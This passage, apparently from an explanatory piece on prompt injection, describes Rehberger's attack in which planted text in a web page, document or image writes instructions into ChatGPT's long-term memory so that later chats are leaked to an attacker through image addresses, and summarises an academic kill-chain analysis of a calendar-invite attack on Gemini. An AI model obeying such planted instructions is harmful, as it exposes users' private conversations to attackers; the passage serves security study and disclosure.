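*Trust No AI* also describes a real-world version of an attack that Greshake's team had tried only in a mock-up, where planted text stores instructions in an assistant's memory. In May 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, and Rehberger found that a web page, document or image could write to it without the user's approval. Because the new Mac app lacked OpenAI's check on image addresses, planted text could save an instruction to send every later conversation, including new chats, to an attacker through image addresses. In a talk at Black Hat Europe, he also made a compromised ChatGPT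 fetch new instructions from a central server, another technique from the team's mock-ups.

Academics have since begun to analyse such attacks as security firms analyse malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into the stages that investigators use for conventional break-ins, and applies them to a version of the calendar attack that opened a video call. The invitation provides the initial access. The attacker does no reconnaissance inside the victim's account and sets up no channel for sending further orders. The video makes the attack a form of spyware. The planted title stays in the calendar after the first conversation, but it takes effect again only if Gemini retrieves that event. Rehberger's planted memory was more persistent, because ChatGPT loaded it into every new chat.
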